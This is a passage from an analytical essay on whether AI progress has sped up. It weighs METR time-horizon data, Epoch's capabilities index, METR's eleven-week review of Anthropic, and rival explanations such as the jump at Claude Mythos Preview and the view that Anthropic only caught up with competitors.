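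Uplift gives a different answer. If AI makes researchers 2.5 times as productive, removing it would cut a company's research output by 60%. By that test, AI already supplies most of the output. But removing the people would probably cut output even more, because nobody would choose problems or correct the agents. The two contributions add up to more than 100% because each makes the other more valuable. Bostrom's definition compares them as though they were separate, which works when AI and people do different tasks but not when they work on the same tasks together.

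The published figures also cover only part of the field. Google says AI is involved "to different degrees" in almost all its work on code, technical design and research ideas. But neither Google nor OpenAI has published a figure comparable to Anthropic's 26%, so we can't tell whether Anthropic is typical.

Reaching crossover wouldn't by itself make the feedback loop strong enough, but progress could still get much faster with a weak loop. METR estimates that Anthropic's pace has doubled. This could happen without the product of the three factors ever reaching 1, because companies are adding chips and staff while AI becomes more useful.

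## Has AI progress already sped up?

METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace has doubled combines two claims: that the company's models are improving faster than they used to, and that this is mostly because AI helps with the research. A company could also speed up by buying more chips or finding a better way to train its models, which would be little evidence about whether AI can drive its own progress. The public evidence is much better for the first claim than for the second.

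### What an acceleration would look like

A regime change would show up in the data as a lasting change of slope. A single model can also land far above the trend, after which progress carries on at the old pace from a higher starting point. Suppose an index stands at 150 and has been rising by 14 points a year:

| Months later | No change | One jump of 10 points | Slope doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
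| 0 | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| 6 | 157 | 167 | 164 |
| 12 | 164 | 174 | 178 |
| 24 | 178 | 188 | 206 |

For the first eight months, the jump looks like a bigger improvement than the doubled slope. After a year, the index that jumped has gained 24 points, so a straight line from start to finish makes progress look 1.7 times as fast as before, even though the underlying pace never changed. The two would be easy to distinguish with two years of data, but most of the evidence about the recent acceleration covers only one.

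Total revenue can also grow faster when no single company's growth has sped up. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing roughly three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's roughly tenfold. Total growth sped up as Anthropic's share of the revenue rose.

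### Time horizons, and the shortage of long tasks

In January 2026, METR recalculated its time horizons using 228 tasks instead of 170. The table shows how long the horizon of the best models took to double, with confidence intervals where METR gave them:

| Models released | Original tasks | Enlarged set |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
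| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The enlarged set's figure for 2019 to 2025 reuses the old estimates for the earliest models. Doubling every 196 days means growing 3.6-fold a year, doubling every 131 days means 7-fold, and doubling every 89 days means 17-fold. Growth is faster in more recent periods, as we would expect if progress had sped up.

But part of the difference comes from the tasks. When METR changed them, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the models were mostly the same. The new set lowered METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

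The time-horizon scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

The 2025 speed-up is more impressive because it came on the harder part of the scale. The time horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, doubling about every 174 days, mostly over the easier part. It then reached 5.3 hours with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, doubling about every 113 days. This comparison uses only three models, and their estimates have wide error bars, but the scale's unevenness doesn't explain the faster pace.

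Measuring what happened next is harder, because METR had too few long tasks. If a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, its success rate falls to 50% only at a length beyond nearly all the tasks in the set. The enlarged set has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR measured how long people take on just five of them. Its estimate for Opus 4.5 had a confidence interval from under 3 hours to over 12. In a January note on the method's limits, a METR researcher said they had no idea whether that model's true horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5 (METR, 2026).

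The problem got worse in May 2026, when METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its public chart, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. So the time horizon became least informative just when AI was starting to do a noticeable share of the research.

METR published new results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some abilities were still improving exponentially, a fast but steady pace.

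The forum essay *METR Time Horizons* considers whether the faster trend is temporary. Much of AI's progress comes from companies buying more chips, and expanding at this rate after 2030 would cost trillions of dollars.

### When the capabilities index got steeper

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks, so it depends less on any one set of tasks. Epoch AI estimated that the best score had grown by about 14 points a year since September 2024, roughly twice the earlier rate.

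Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether the break was real, using the ECI, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks and a coding benchmark called WeirdML. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a particular date, and compared how well each predicted the following six months.

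For every measure except WeirdML, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for *reasoning models* and one for the rest. Reasoning models learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. The first ones appeared in late 2024. Their line starts with a jump in performance and is two to three times as steep as the other. Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so the exact growth rate is uncertain.

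AI can't have caused much of this acceleration by doing research, because coding agents were still poor in 2024. Progress can therefore double in speed when people find a better training method.

AI progress may also have sped up more on some tasks than on others. The three measures that accelerated mostly test programming and mathematics, which are well suited to reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. Progress on WeirdML showed no acceleration. That test gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and companies haven't focused their training on this kind of test. However, WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a speedup would have been hard to detect.

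In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the ECI, five points above the previous record, GPT-6 Astra's 169. At 14 points a year, five points is a little over four months of progress. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, note that 174 is above the trend for reasoning models before Astra. But one high score can't show whether the slope of the trend has changed, and record scores tend to be slightly too high because the top model is more likely than the others to have been lucky.

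Epoch AI has also changed how it calculates the index. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes the new version, which has better-justified estimates of uncertainty. Anyone looking for a break in the trend should compare only scores from the same version.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Companies use their newest models before releasing them, so public benchmark scores arrive late, but METR saw internal ones. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with a team equivalent to two and a half full-time staff. The team interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on benchmark scores, staff numbers, AI use and training compute. Anthropic also shared its own analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work, and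 forecasts for a future model.

METR took no payment, though it had free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR couldn't freely explore Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. After considering other evidence, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

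The 1.9 figure depends on how METR analysed the scores, and other reasonable choices give values from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. It thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025, but was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

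METR's staff seem to have hoped for a different result. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

But outsiders can't check the reasoning about the cause. Anthropic could redact anything confidential, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't see the full version, says the removed material includes METR's reasons for thinking that AI is behind the continuing fast pace. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. The missing evidence might not settle the question. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain.

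METR also concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. The public version said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the overall factor exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement was consistent with the private estimate, but it gave a misleading impression of how close the company was to its own threshold.

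### Was Mythos Preview a one-off jump?

Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, was so much better than Anthropic's earlier models that it could make a steady trend look like an acceleration. It belonged to a new class of models larger than Opus, which had been the company's largest. Moving to a larger model gives a company a one-off gain, which it can't repeat every few months without an enormous increase in spending.

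Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to people rather than AI. It interviewed the researchers involved, who confirmed that the AI models available at the time had given them no significant help. Anthropic wouldn't say publicly what the advance was. If Anthropic was right, the largest single improvement in the record isn't evidence of AI speeding up its own development.

Mowshowitz accepts that someone looking only at public models could see one jump at Mythos and otherwise no change in pace. The scores METR published for internal models keep rising quickly after Mythos, which makes this view much harder to argue.

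Forum user dprkay (2026) tested a combination of the two in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrawing METR's chart with a jump at Mythos followed by a new trend line. The data fitted well, but only if the line after the jump was 1.63 times as steep as the line before it. When the new trend started ten weeks later, to give researchers time to use the model, the ratio was 1.69. These fits, which dprkay had Claude draw, are informal and rely on a few noisy points, but they suggest that a one-off jump explains only part of the acceleration.

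As dprkay notes, METR's finding about training compute may mean only that computing power wasn't growing faster than before. In that case, Anthropic could still have used an unusually large amount for Mythos and less than the trend for the Opus models around it, which would produce a jump even if the company's computing power kept growing at the same rate.

### Did Anthropic just catch up?

In a comment on METR's findings in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist offers a better rival explanation by separating the ECI scores by company. The 2024 acceleration is mostly OpenAI's. Anthropic's models show no break that year, but their slope also roughly doubled in late 2025.

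Each company therefore sped up once, by about the same factor. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration. Perhaps Anthropic's came from the same change, a large expansion of reinforcement learning, made a year later. As with revenue, the best score in the field can then rise faster because a different company has taken the lead.

The timing fits this explanation well. Claude took on most of its share of Anthropic's research only between February and August 2026. If AI were the main cause, the company's progress might have sped up gradually over those months, but a single abrupt speedup in late 2025 fits the data about as well. OpenAI also uses AI agents heavily, so if agents can double the pace of progress, its models should show a second acceleration, but on nostalgebraist's reading they don't yet.

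One reasonable reply is that AI's help has to keep growing just to hold progress at a faster pace, so a growing contribution from AI could look like a straight line. Another is that METR saw how much computing Anthropic devoted to reinforcement learning and still attributed most of the acceleration to AI. This is some evidence for AI's role, but METR's estimate is about the *current* acceleration, and METR agrees that the break in late 2025 had other causes too. The original speed-up may well have come from better training, with AI's help now sustaining it.

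Staff growth is a weaker explanation. Of the 11 Anthropic researchers quoted in METR's assessment, two mentioned hiring, one of them as the biggest factor. But the company was also hiring before October 2025, and steady growth in staff would help to produce a steady trend. To explain a steeper one, the number of good researchers would have had to start growing faster. (Another of the 11 favoured a cause other than AI, but Anthropic redacted what it was.)

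### Faster at what?

METR's conclusion covers well-specified tasks, which don't include choosing what to research. The November update to its time horizons included some less well-specified work. Newsroom America reports that AI models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers judged none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

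In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues that benchmark trends greatly exaggerate what AI can do inside companies. He compares time horizons estimated from ECI scores with new data on real work at OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the estimated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

A 33-fold gap mainly concerns the level of ability rather than how fast it grows. It equals about five doublings, so if both horizons doubled every 131 days, performance on real work would be less than two years behind the benchmarks and improving just as fast. METR also found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software tasks, but similar exponential growth across fields. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is widening, since OpenAI's internal horizon grew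 much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations imply. That evidence covers only four months at one company, but if this pattern holds, progress on messy research tasks hasn't sped up as much as the indexes suggest.

Well-specified tasks may matter more in AI development than elsewhere, though, because much of AI research consists of writing code and running experiments with measurable results.

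### Could AI's help account for a doubling?

Estimates of how much AI speeds up researchers provide a way to check whether progress has sped up without relying on the redacted evidence. Cotra estimates that software progress must run 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the pace of overall progress. This implies that software normally supplies between half and two-thirds of progress, and computing power supplies the rest. Kwa estimates an uplift of 2.5 for the second quarter of 2026, which makes research about 1.7 times as fast. Overall progress would then be 1.35 to 1.5 times as fast.

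That is about 40–50% of the acceleration METR measured, well short of 80%. To reach 80%, AI would have had to make researchers roughly 3.7 to 5 times as productive by the same rule, or more once we allow for ideas getting harder to find. This could have happened by October, since Claude took on much more of the work over the summer. Cotra reports that Anthropic staff informally put the gain from internal models at about 12 times, though such estimates have been much too high before. So AI probably contributed substantially to the faster pace, but the public evidence doesn't show that it was the main cause.
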